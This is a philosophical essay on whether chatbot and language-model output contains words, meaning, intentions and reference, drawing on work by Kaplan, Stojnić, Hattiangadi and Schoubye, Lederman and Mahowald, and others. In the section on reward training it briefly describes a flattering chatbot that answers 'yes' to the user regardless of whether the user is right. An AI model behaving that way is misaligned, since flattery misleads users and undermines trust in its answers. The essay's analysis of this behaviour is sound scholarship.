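All of this assumes that the output contains words, which Greenberg doubted. He compared the random program to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose tracks in the sand happen to look like English.

The best-known view that ties words to intentions comes from the philosopher David Kaplan, who holds that a speaker's intention determines which word the speaker has produced. Two marks can look alike without being occurrences of the same word. For example, English has two words spelled "racket", one for the sports equipment, which goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and one for a loud noise, which began as an imitation of a sound. On Kaplan's view, someone who sincerely intends to repeat a word does repeat it, even if it comes out badly. These repetitions connect each speaker's use of a word to earlier uses.

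A chatbot's output can also be traced back through its training data to human uses of words. But on Kaplan's view, the chatbot does not continue the chain of uses if it does not intend to repeat anything. According to Mallory, the philosopher Stefano Predelli goes further, holding that all linguistic activity requires an agent with intentions, so machine-generated text contains no linguistic tokens.

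Mallory quotes Cappelen's counterexample to the view that a word must begin with an intention. Someone finds a note on the ground and uses it to ask people for a quarter. Later it turns out that nobody wrote the note, and that the marks may have come from an accidental ink spill. Anyone who holds the view has to say that the marks were not English and that the person never used them to ask for a quarter. Cappelen calls both claims "preposterous".

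The second claim is hard to believe. But the person who held up the note did intend to ask for money, so a defender of intentions could say that the marks became words when someone used them as words. Cappelen's example therefore refutes the view that the intention must come from whoever or whatever made the marks, but it does not show that the ink was already English while the note lay on the ground. The defender could give the same reply about a user who pastes a chatbot's sentence into a letter, since the user then supplies an intention, whether or not the sentence already had meaning.

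Mallory suggests that part of the dispute is about what "word" means. If it means a written shape, there can be words on a screen or even in a cloud. If it means a unit of communication that someone produced intentionally, there are none on the chatbot's screen.

Una Stojnić rejects the appeal to intentions even for people. Stone and Stojnić base their case on how psychologists think people produce speech. A speaker first forms a message. The concepts in it activate entries in a mental store of words, and the activation spreads to related entries, so the concept of a dog activates "dog" but also "bark", "bone" and "cat". A fast, automatic and unconscious step called lexical selection then picks out the most active entry, and later stages give it a grammatical form and a sound.

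Sometimes the process selects the wrong entry, and a speaker who intends to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". Stojnić concludes that the speaker said "bat", because that is the entry the process selected. If the intention determined the word, the speaker would have said "racket" with a very strange pronunciation, and a reporter who quoted "bat" would have misquoted. By contrast, a speaker who says "fig beet" for "big feet" has selected the right entries but swapped their first sounds, so on this account the words are still "big" and "feet".

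On Stojnić's view, two utterances contain the same word if the entries behind them go back through a chain of speakers to the same coining. Wind and waves don't select entries, so they don't produce words. Stone and Stojnić argue that a language model has something like entries, because its training leads it to represent the two words spelled "racket" differently, and those representations influence its output. The two studies they cite for this concern BERT, an older model that researchers use mainly to analyse text, so applying the result to current chatbots requires a further inference. Stone and Stojnić also accept that a malfunctioning model may sometimes output no word at all.

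The slip with "bat" is good evidence that a speaker can say a word without intending that particular word. It is weaker evidence that saying a word requires no intention at all, since the speaker still intended to say something in English. A follower of Kaplan could instead require only that general intention, which a chatbot may lack.

The random program is a borderline case for Stojnić's account. If it prints random letters, it is like the waves. If it picks from a list of English words that someone typed in, each word has a human history and the program does select it. But the list does not connect "janitor" with a meaning or a part of speech, as a person's mental entry for the word does. If the program printed "bat", nothing in it would settle whether this was the word for the animal or the one for the sports equipment, whereas a chatbot usually has a context that would.

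### What a reporter can safely quote

Under all of these theories, a reporter can write that the screen showed "I am a janitor". Predelli denies that the screen showed words, but not that it showed those shapes. "The program printed four words" is less safe, unless "word" just means a shape. The reporter can also safely add what the sentence means in English, because that is a claim about English, not the output. For example, a reporter can write that Claude produced the string "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and that in English this sentence means that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

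The direct quotation "Claude said, 'Madrid is the capital of Spain'" is acceptable if "said" is used as in "the sign said", but on Oishi's account direct quotation also requires a speech act. The indirect report "Claude said that Madrid is the capital of Spain" requires the output to have content. Stone and Stojnić hold that it does, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny it. Mallory considers such reports literally false but thinks they can still be informative. Mixed quotations and reports that use "according to Claude" also require the output to have content.

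This requirement holds even when the verb is in scare quotes. Someone who writes that Claude "said" that Madrid is the capital of Spain expresses doubt about whether Claude can say things. But the rest of the sentence still presents the output as having content, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny it has.

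## The argument that machine output means nothing

An indirect report needs output that has content, so it matters how a sentence on a screen comes to mean anything at all. Stone and Stojnić present the difficulty as three claims that philosophers have found reasons to believe:

1. Chatbot text is meaningful.
2. Text is meaningful only if whoever or whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
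3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Any two of the claims rule out the third, and each has opponents. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that chatbot text is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires such intentions, as does Grindrod (2024) in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*.

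If "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" means nothing when a chatbot outputs it, then the output is not false, and anyone who denies that the text is meaningful must reword the common complaint that chatbots state falsehoods. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reword it by describing such outputs as false on their most natural interpretation. Stone and Stojnić find this way of talking cumbersome, but it is workable.

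The argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* has two premises. The first is that a string has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer had certain intentions and other attitudes. The second is that language models cannot have attitudes of the right kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the English sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has a meaning, but they deny that the string Claude produced has it.

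### What a speaker's intention settles

Suppose Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." English has two unrelated words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment, so she could be making either of two claims. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, which one she is making depends on what she intends.

In the most persuasive version of the case, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in the window, mistakes it for the animal, and calls it a bat. Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the equipment. If they were right, she would have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If that is correct, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the circumstances and the audience's interpretation both supported the other meaning.

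Someone who overhears Sita without knowing which kind of bat she means can still report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window," and the report means whatever Sita meant. Someone who reports a chatbot's ambiguous answer in the same way relies on intentions that, according to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, do not exist. If they are right, the report has no definite content either.

Pronouns cause similar trouble. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them, which makes four readings. Most readers will assume Maya is wearing her own glasses. But if they know that Sita has poor eyesight and needs her red glasses to see that far, they can easily take both pronouns to refer to Sita.

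The truth of "Malik is quite tall" depends on whom Sita is comparing him with. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, the sentence is true if she is comparing him with boys his age, but false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye put the average height of boys his age at 102 to 109 cm, "according to ChatGPT". Citing ChatGPT is consistent with their argument that its output is meaningless, because they hold that readers can learn from such output by reading a meaning into it.

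Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a system without intentions output any of these sentences, nothing would determine what it had said. They allow an exception for "tall" when the system is "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt". The exception is large, since a chatbot's output nearly always follows a prompt. If a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old, the question supplies the comparison. By the same reasoning, if a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal", the question should determine which sense "bat" has. Hattiangadi and Schoubye insist that it does not, and they do not explain why a prompt can determine the comparison for "tall" but not the sense of "bat".

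Besides, a sentence can have an unsettled meaning without being meaningless. On all four readings of the sentence about the glasses, either Sita or Maya was wearing red glasses, and a reporter could report that much. So these cases show at most that some outputs fail to make one definite claim, and the same problem does not obviously arise for "Madrid is the capital of Spain".

### From ambiguous sentences to all sentences

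Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore give a more general argument. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves. As the American philosopher David Lewis pointed out, there are infinitely many possible languages, and in one of them "Madrid is the capital of Spain" could mean that snow is white. What a string means in English depends on conventions, which are arbitrary and change over time, as the conventions for "awful" and "bully" did. Something must determine which conventions apply when someone uses a string, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it is the speaker's intention.

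In their example, Sita says, "There is something in the boot." In Canadian English, a boot is footwear, but in British English it can also be a car's trunk. Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. Since any word could belong to some other possible language, they conclude that every use of a word needs an intention behind it.

Something must connect a string with English, but the argument does not show that only the producer's intention can do so. English gives "bat" two meanings, and the producer's intention decides between them. But the rival meanings of "Madrid is the capital of Spain" come from languages that nobody speaks, and the user's English question or the English writing in the training data might be enough to exclude them. Several philosophers have proposed replacements for intentions along these lines.

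The boot example also counts against the general conclusion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a speaker cannot make a word mean anything she likes, as Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty tries to do. Among Canadians in Toronto, Sita can't use "boot" for the back of a car, because she has no reason to think they will understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that if she tried, her remark might seem misleading or even a lie. But it could only be a lie if her words meant that there was something in a piece of footwear, which she never intended to say. Her words would then get their meaning from the place and the audience, against her intention.

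Both examples fit a narrower principle, that a speaker's intention determines which of the meanings left open by local conventions applies. This explains why Sita's intention determines what "bat" means in the window but not what "boot" means in Toronto. The principle does not support extending the argument from ambiguous sentences to all sentences. To make that extension, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need at least the further claim that a string is not in English unless its producer intended to use English.

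### The ant in the sand

Putnam's ant seems to support that claim. In the original story, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not intend to depict him, and most people would agree that it has not drawn his picture. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version, the trail happens to spell "A bat is stuck in the window". They say it has no meaning, except in the trivial sense that any marks could mean something in some possible language. If Sita reads the trail as a sentence, she gives it only ersatz meaning, by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it.

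This is the limiting case because the ant lacks everything that might connect its trail with English. It has no intentions and has had no contact with the language, so the trail would look the same if English had never existed. A chatbot's answer about Madrid, however, depends on both the question and the training data. If the user asks about Portugal instead, the output will normally name Lisbon, and if the training data had all been French, the output would be in French. So people can agree that the ant's trail is meaningless but disagree about whether that is because the ant has no intentions or because it has had no contact with English.

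Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a machine without intentions can produce meaningful text. They say a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because Carson intended something by her words and the copier preserved them. A chatbot falls between the ant and the copier, since human writing shapes its output but usually no human intended the particular answer it gives.

### Explicit and implicit intentions

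People rarely think about what their words mean as they talk. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, uses points like this against theories that say all language use requires Grice's communicative intentions. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" is communicating, but the child probably doesn't intend a parent to recognise an intention and respond because of it. An official who says "I now pronounce you ..." depends more on an institution than on a private plan to change anyone's beliefs.

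Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer most such examples because they require much less than Grice did. They define an explicit intention as a thought that is made up of concepts and that the person could put into words. An implicit intention need not meet either condition. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, both connected to the word "bat". If a belief that contains her concept of the animal leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", then she implicitly intends to say that the animal is stuck there. Her intention is just this link between what she thinks and what she says. The child probably has an implicit intention too, since a desire for the cookie leads the child to use the word "want".

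But the less an intention requires, the easier it is for a machine to have one. To show that a chatbot lacks Grice's intentions, a critic needs only to show that it has no plans about what its audience will recognise. To show that it lacks implicit intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to show that nothing inside it both represents what its words are about and leads it to output them. Whether anything does is partly an empirical question about neural networks.

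### Fragments, prediction and chance

One of their reasons is how software splits text into fragments. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. On English text it is likely to produce fragments such as "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". Many fragments are neither words nor meaningful parts of words, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the network loses even the information about which units have meaning. From then on it works only with numbers. Networks of the same design also process images, proteins and brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that such a network has no way of knowing whether its numbers stand for language or "the brain activity of a fish".

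People face a similar problem with speech, which has no gaps between the words. Stone and Stojnić note that the same sounds could be "I want a racket" or "I want to rack it", so listeners must work out where the words are. A network may likewise use the surrounding text to recover what the splitting obscured. The comparison with proteins and fish concerns the network's design before training. Training on English gives the network different numbers from training on proteins, so we cannot infer from the shared design what the trained network represents.

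Another reason is that developers train these models to predict text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about which fragments of text tend to occur together, and that if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next fragment. But the goal of a training process does not settle which internal states it produces. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, yet humans have intentions about many things besides reproduction. Similarly, a model might get better at predicting text about trains by representing trains, though it is disputed whether text alone can teach a system what words are about.

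Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. She understands the names, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and says so because she believes it. A language model splits the question into fragments, computes probabilities, picks a fragment and starts again. This describes the steps accurately, but a similar description of Sita's brain, as a series of signals between nerve cells, would not refer to Jackson Heights either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need to show that no higher-level description of the model would refer to it.

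Finally, they point out that the choice of fragments is partly random. Engineers control the randomness with a setting called temperature. At low temperatures the system nearly always picks the most probable fragment, and at high temperatures it picks improbable ones more often. Sita can also choose among wordings, but hers all express the same thing, whereas a model's options can lead to incompatible answers. When a model gives both "Madrid" and "Barcelona" a substantial probability, chance may decide which city the answer names. It is hard to believe that such a system intended to convey that the capital is Madrid.

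This reason applies only when the model's probabilities are divided between different answers. If nearly all the probability is on answers that name Madrid, chance affects only the wording. Engineers can also remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the system always picks the most probable fragment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye presumably do not think this change would make the output meaningful, so the randomness cannot be what makes it meaningless.

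### One "bat" or two inside the model

The network represents each fragment of text as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most specific claim is that "bat" has the same vector whether the text is about mammals or sport. Even if this vector leads the model to output "bat", they say, nothing makes the word refer to one kind of bat rather than the other. They cite Lake and Murphy's *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), but Lake and Murphy say this only about the first stage of processing.

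At that stage, the network looks up a stored vector for each fragment, called its input embedding, which is indeed the same for every "bat". The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector at every position with information from other positions. In simplified form, the update is:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here hᵢ is the current vector at position *i*, and vⱼ is information the network computes from the vector at position *j*. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for positions that matter more to position *i*. The word "cave" earlier in the text can change the vector for "bat" in one direction, and "cricket" can change it in another. The resulting vectors are called contextual embeddings because they differ from one occurrence of a word to the next.

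Lake and Murphy tested this with the word "bank" in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They took the vector for "bank" from the last layer and compared it with the vectors for four other words, each in the sentence "She sees the ...". They used cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

| Compared with | She sees the bank. | She swims toward the bank. | She deposits it at the bank. |
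|---|---|---|---|
| treasury | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| ATM | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| shore | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| beach | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

BERT's vector for "bank" moved closer to "shore" and "beach" when the sentence mentioned swimming, and back towards the financial words when it mentioned a deposit. GPT-2, an early text-generating model, behaved similarly. BERT also distinguished "lead" the metal from "lead" the advantage in a game, but GPT-2's vector was closer to the advantage every time, even in "She lifted the lead". Lake and Murphy say the test is not very difficult. It shows a vector shifting towards the right meaning, but not that the model represents lead as, for instance, heavy and poisonous.

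Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, looked inside the smallest version of GPT-2 using a different method, a sparse autoencoder. This second network breaks the model's vectors down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers gave the model 1,112 pairs of sentences that shared a word. The word had the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with the "space" where astronauts walk and the "space" between someone's teeth. They checked whether the most active feature for the word was the same in both sentences. Features from deeper layers were generally better at separating different meanings, which suggests that the model works out the meaning of a word gradually.

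The argument from a single vector fails because something inside BERT and GPT-2 does vary with the meaning of an ambiguous word. Both models are far smaller than those behind current chatbots. But the results do not refute the objection that the vectors only track which words tend to appear together, or Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations.

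Timing is also a problem. When a chatbot outputs "bat", it computes the word's contextual embedding only after it has picked the word and added it to the text. It picks the word using the vector at the previous position. That vector also depends on context, including any question about flying mammals, but these experiments tested words that the researchers had supplied. They show that a model can register which meaning a word has, as a reader does. An implicit intention would require a state that represents the animal before "bat" appears and leads the model to output that word.

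### Reward training and audiences

Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but for different reasons. They start from the reward model, whose scores developers use to adjust a chatbot. Someone with a communicative intention wants to convey a particular content, but nothing guarantees that a reward model will consistently give higher scores to texts with that content.

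Their example of a flattering system can be adapted to Spain. A user asks whether the capital is Madrid or Barcelona and adds, "I think it's Madrid." The system outputs "Yes, it's Madrid". If the user had guessed Barcelona, it would still have output "Yes, it's Madrid". It has learned to favour the word "yes", whether or not the user is right.

Stone and Stojnić also rely on a theory, associated with the American philosopher Michael Bratman, that intending something means committing oneself to it. A person who intends to catch the six o'clock train stops considering plans that would make them miss it. Reward training teaches a system to choose high-scoring text, but it is not clear that this commits the system to anything. Finally, the scores reflect what raters liked overall, not what the current user believes. Grice required a speaker to aim to affect the audience's mind by having the audience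 recognise that aim, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a reward model.

These are reasons to doubt that chatbots have the intentions Grice described. They have less force against implicit intentions, which require no commitment and no theory of the audience. Only the point about content applies directly to both kinds of intention, because a system that favours "yes" regardless of what the word means is not using it to express a thought.

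Other writers base the same doubt on goals. Bennett (2023) argues in *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* that people's intentions come from their feelings, and that language models mean nothing by their responses because no feelings drive them. Lake and Murphy argue that people choose words to suit their ideas and plans, while chat systems only react to users in statistically appropriate ways. Programs that book flights do pursue a goal, they add, but mostly output ready-made sentences.

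In the slides for *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology* (2024), the linguist Emily Bender is also willing to credit a flight-booking program with a limited intent, which is to find out what the customer needs and give information about matching flights. She treats a sign or a calculator as representing only the intent of the people behind it. For chatbots like the early program ELIZA, she suggests at most an intent to output engaging text on the right topic, which is too remote from what the words mean. On this view, the test is whether the system's goal has anything to do with the content of its sentences.

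### Whether agents are different

By that standard, the agentic models of 2026 are harder to dismiss than a chatbot that answers one question. They break a task into steps, run programs, check the results and ask the user for missing details. An agent that asks "Which city are you leaving from?" because it cannot book a ticket without the answer has a goal that fits its question as closely as the flight-booking program's goal fits its own. Unlike that program, the agent does not rely on ready-made sentences.

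Stone and Stojnić think that such systems make communicative intentions even harder to attribute. They say that hidden instructions, retrieved documents, extra processing by agents and step-by-step reasoning may make the output more coherent, but that the same reward model still guides the choice of text. They also say that the added machinery makes the basis of the system's choices less transparent. But a lack of transparency would make any intentions harder to detect, so it is not evidence that there are none.

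Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other reasons apply to agents to different degrees. Developers can now reward an agent for a result that software can check, such as a program that runs correctly, so human ratings are no longer the only thing shaping its output. An agent that writes a plan and then follows it also rules out some later options, much as Bratman's theory requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object that the written plan is just more meaningless output, but it still affects what the agent does next, and commitment in Bratman's theory consists largely of such effects.

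The point about audiences still has force. An agent can have the goal of finishing a program without intending to inform anyone, and Leighton warns against confusing such ordinary intentions with communicative ones. Communicative intentions are most plausible behind messages that help with a task only if someone understands them, such as a question to the user or instructions to another agent. But Grice's definition also requires the agent to plan for the recipient to recognize its intention, and success at the task does not show that the agent planned for this.

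Stone and Stojnić's doubts about communicative intentions therefore remain reasonable when a chatbot answers a plain question about the capital of Spain. Whether agents have such intentions is an open question. If some agents have the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require, then "Madrid is the capital of Spain" could be meaningful when one of those agents outputs it but not when a simpler chatbot does, and a reader who saw only the sentence could not tell whether it was meaningful.

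## Meaning that does not depend on the machine's intentions

A departure board has no intentions, yet passengers are surely right to take the words "Platform 4" on it in their ordinary sense. Text can therefore get its meaning from something other than the machine that displays it. For chatbots, philosophers have proposed that the meaning comes from the designers' purposes, the human writing in the training data, the history that connects a name with its bearer, or the conventions of the language. If any of these is enough, "Claude said that Madrid is the capital of Spain" can be a true report even if Claude intends nothing.

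Natural meaning, the kind smoke has when it indicates fire, is a less promising candidate. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) considered it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* but could not say what a chatbot's text would indicate in this way.

### Design

The American philosopher John Haugeland explained how a machine that only shuffles symbols can produce meaningful results. Its rules apply to the shapes of the symbols, regardless of what they stand for. People look for an interpretation on which the outputs, as Stone and Stojnić quote him, "consistently make reasonable sense" given the inputs and the other outputs. A pocket calculator passes this test when we read its digits in the usual way, because its sums are correct. If we read "7" as six and "6" as seven, many of them are wrong. Searle's remark that we extend our own intentionality to our tools is consistent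 with this account. He called such attributions metaphorical because he thought tools have no intentionality of their own.

This account suits weather forecasts and form letters, whose designers planned the wording to fit the data. The designers do not need to have met the customers a letter addresses. People also address strangers without computers, as on a roadside billboard that says "Jesus loves you."

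In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler gives the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and each get messages from Bank of America that begin "Message for SAMUEL". One message refers to the father and another to the son, although nobody at the bank had either of them in mind. When the father filled in the bank's form, he meant himself by "Samuel", and the bank's computer then used that name in its messages to him. Wheeler treats this as a case of collective intentionality, in which the bank and its customers share a purpose that no single person has to be thinking about.

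A chatbot is harder to fit into this account, because it generally has no data to put into words and its engineers do not design the content of its output. In one conversation, ChatGPT referred to a writer's essays as "those pieces". Stone and Stojnić point out that no designer had decided that ChatGPT would need to refer to the essays, or that it would use these words to do so.

Wheeler replies that a general purpose is enough. When a thermostat displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", it displays a truth, because it is doing what its makers built it to do. Similarly, developers design a language model to produce true sentences relevant to users' questions, and when they succeed, the sentences are true. To show that origins matter, Wheeler imagines an exact duplicate of a language model that comes into existence by accident, like the duplicate of a man that lightning creates in a swamp in Davidson's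 thought experiment. The accidental model would produce the same strings, but none of them would be true.

Lederman and Mahowald discuss a similar proposal and reject it. They accept that a very precise thermometer can report a temperature nobody has ever thought about, because its maker had a general intention that the numbers stand for temperatures. But suppose Team A builds a language model to measure how probable sentences are, and Team B builds the "same" model as a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd to conclude that only Team B's model generates meaningful text.

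This may not be so odd, since the vending machine that moved to Panama also stayed the same inside while the meaning of its states changed with its owners' purposes. A more serious problem is that a maker's general purpose cannot give the output meaning without a suitable mechanism. The programmer of the random janitor program could intend every string it prints to be a true statement in English, but that intention would not make "I am a janitor" a statement about anyone. The thermometer's maker succeeds because the number on the display varies with the temperature.

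A chatbot's "Madrid" must be connected to Madrid somehow, and Wheeler thinks the human writing in the training data connects them. He accepts that a chatbot's sentences are true or false only because people intentionally produced that writing. His claim that developers design chatbots to produce truths is also generous, since a reward model scores outputs by what raters prefer rather than by whether they are true. Design may explain why we should read a chatbot's output as English, but the meaning of its sentences about Spain seems to depend on the people who wrote about Spain.

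### Copying

Lederman and Mahowald develop this thought in defending "bibliotechnism", their name for a view held by the psychologist Alison Gopnik, among others. The view is that language models are cultural technologies like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning. The same words in a printed copy have derivative meaning, because a causal chain connects them to the biographer's words. Nobody has to supervise the chain, so even if a page falls out of its binding and flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare.

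The obvious objection is that chatbots write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach it through three simple programs:

- The first copies long passages from its data word for word. It is in effect a photocopier, and its output is meaningful.
- Another copies single words, choosing them at random. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the words happen to line up as "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that is a fluke, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that the result is not a sentence.
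- A third takes a sentence and replaces each name in it with another name from its data. From the sentence about Shakespeare it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever written or thought this, but it is meaningful, and false.

The program that swaps names succeeds because it reliably preserves the structure of the sentence it starts with. A chatbot would have to preserve more than grammar, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that it preserves intelligibility. Their rough test is whether a model reliably produces intelligible text if its data are intelligible, and would produce unintelligible text if they were not. Chatbots clearly pass the first part and very plausibly pass the second.

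This also gives them an answer to the argument that chatbots process fragments and not words. A photocopier responds to ink, but the copy means the same thing whichever property of the ink the machine detects, because words still go in and words still come out.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, but only because the machine preserves the meaning of the original. A handwritten copy of *Silent Spring* so careless that it loses Carson's intentions does not preserve the book's meaning, and a photograph of an ant's trail means no more than the trail does. They define an intelligible expression as one that someone could understand in line with the conventions of a language, and they pose a dilemma about what "understand" requires. If a reader can understand a string without matching the producer's communicative intentions, then any string is intelligible, because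 it fits the conventions of some possible language, and the output has only ersatz meaning. If understanding does require that match, nobody can understand a chatbot's output, because the chatbot has no such intentions.

A third possibility is that the reader's interpretation has to match what the words mean in the language of the training data. This condition is harder to satisfy than fitting some possible language, and it does not require the chatbot to have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that only an intention can determine which language a string belongs to, but the photocopier example was supposed to challenge that premise.

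They also apply Lederman and Mahowald's own test in a thought experiment about a community that speaks English\*, which has the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. If the statistical patterns in the community's writing were exactly those of our English, a model trained on English\* would end up with the same internal numbers as a model trained on English, and would give the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that language models are sensitive only to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility.

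However, the thought experiment changes only what the text means, not whether people can understand it. Speakers of English\* understand one another, so the model still turns intelligible data into intelligible output. A photocopier is just as insensitive to meaning as the model. If an author in that community wrote a book with the same words as *Silent Spring*, a photocopier would produce copies identical to ours, and they would mean whatever that author meant. If insensitivity to meaning made a machine's output meaningless, photocopies would be meaningless too.

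The comparison is also weaker because a photocopy has one original, whereas a machine's sentence may have many in the training data, as "Madrid is the capital of Spain" does, or none, if it is new. Lederman and Mahowald rely on the judgement that when a process assembles words in the right way, the words keep their meanings and gain a combined meaning. They admit that some cases are borderline. A program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before it might produce "Shakespeare wrote plays", but "Shakespeare" would affect its choice of "plays" only through the word "wrote".

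They also raise a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for the person and state true facts under that name. The output described a "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called him that before, so there was no earlier use of the name to copy.

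The user's intention might explain what the name refers to, because the user asked for a name and meant it to refer to whomever the text described. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random program had generated the same request by chance. They suggest that such cases are evidence that language models have intentions.

Stone and Stojnić think this is unnecessary. Suppose a friend playing the game tries to describe the revolutionary politician Paul Barras but misremembers the facts and produces the same text. They say the text is still about Robespierre. Someone who ties names to intentions would say the friend referred to Barras and got the facts wrong, so the example will not persuade everyone. But it suggests how to extend the copying account. If "French Revolution" and "Committee of Public Safety" inherit their meanings from human writing,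 a description that uses them may be enough to determine whom the new name refers to.

### Chains of reference

The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers that goes back to the original naming. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein, because other people passed the name on to them.

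The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. *On the referential capacity of language models*, by Baggio and Murphy, discusses their example of a friend called Luke who texts "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, but it is still about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even if Luke knows nothing else about him. If ants traced the same sentence in the sand by chance, they would not have said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model's "Peano" is more like Luke's than the ants', because the model got the name from texts in which people used it to refer to Peano.

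Kripke added, however, that to continue the chain, a speaker who hears a name must, in words that Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference". If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, my use of the name does not refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention must be very slight, since many speakers could not put it into words. They suggest it may be only a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that a language model cannot have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that even a slight intention requires a concept of Peano that leads the speaker to use the name, and they deny that language models have such concepts.

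In a passage that Green quotes, the philosopher Steffen Koch argues that a language model does not need the intention, because its developers designed it to apply words "in just the same way" as the texts it learns from. Green doubts this because one of those texts might record someone calling a beach ball red while looking at it, and a text-only model cannot see the ball. Koch also considers a weaker condition, that a speaker merely must not intend to use the name differently, which a model without intentions would meet automatically. But Green notes that if someone who had been talking about "Obama" told us she had no intention of referring to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to the former president.

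Wheeler also rejects Koch's argument. He compares training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where it doesn't matter that Kant was expressing thoughts. He supports this with ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is weak evidence because he grants that ChatGPT cannot observe its own workings. The comparison also overlooks that training enables a model to use "Peano" in sentences about arithmetic and Italy, much as people do, whereas counting "and" does not enable anyone to use the word.

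Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's account of reference does not require an intention. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye present it, a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information in its training data. If most of the information that a model associates with "Peano" comes from Peano, the name refers to him, even if much of it is false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a language model has one vector for the name. Either no Muhammad is the dominant source, or a famous boxer is. If the boxer is the dominant source, a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

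Green considers a model whose training data mention both Aristotle the philosopher and Aristotle Onassis, the Greek shipping magnate. This is a problem for a rule that assigns each name a single source. Green says that the name is simply ambiguous, as it is among people. The model starts with one vector for the name, but later layers adjust it to the context, as they did with "bank" in BERT. A sentence about the doctrine of the four causes will probably concern the philosopher, and one about Jackie Onassis will probably concern the magnate. In some cases there may be no fact about which man the name refers to, but human speech is sometimes ambiguous in this way too.

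The credit score has a simpler answer. The chatbot would presumably get the customer's name from his message or from a bank's records, so the relevant chain starts there and not in the training data, just as the chain behind "Message for SAMUEL" started with the bank's form. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's more general objection still stands. Most effects do not represent their causes, so Cappelen and Dever need to explain what makes these causal connections count as reference.

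Chains also explain only part of language. Baggio and Murphy accept the argument for names and for words like "water", but they ask what object "democracy" would trace back to, or where a language model is when it outputs "here". In "Madrid is the capital of Spain", chains might supply the references of "Madrid" and "Spain", but they do not explain how "is the capital of" connects the two.

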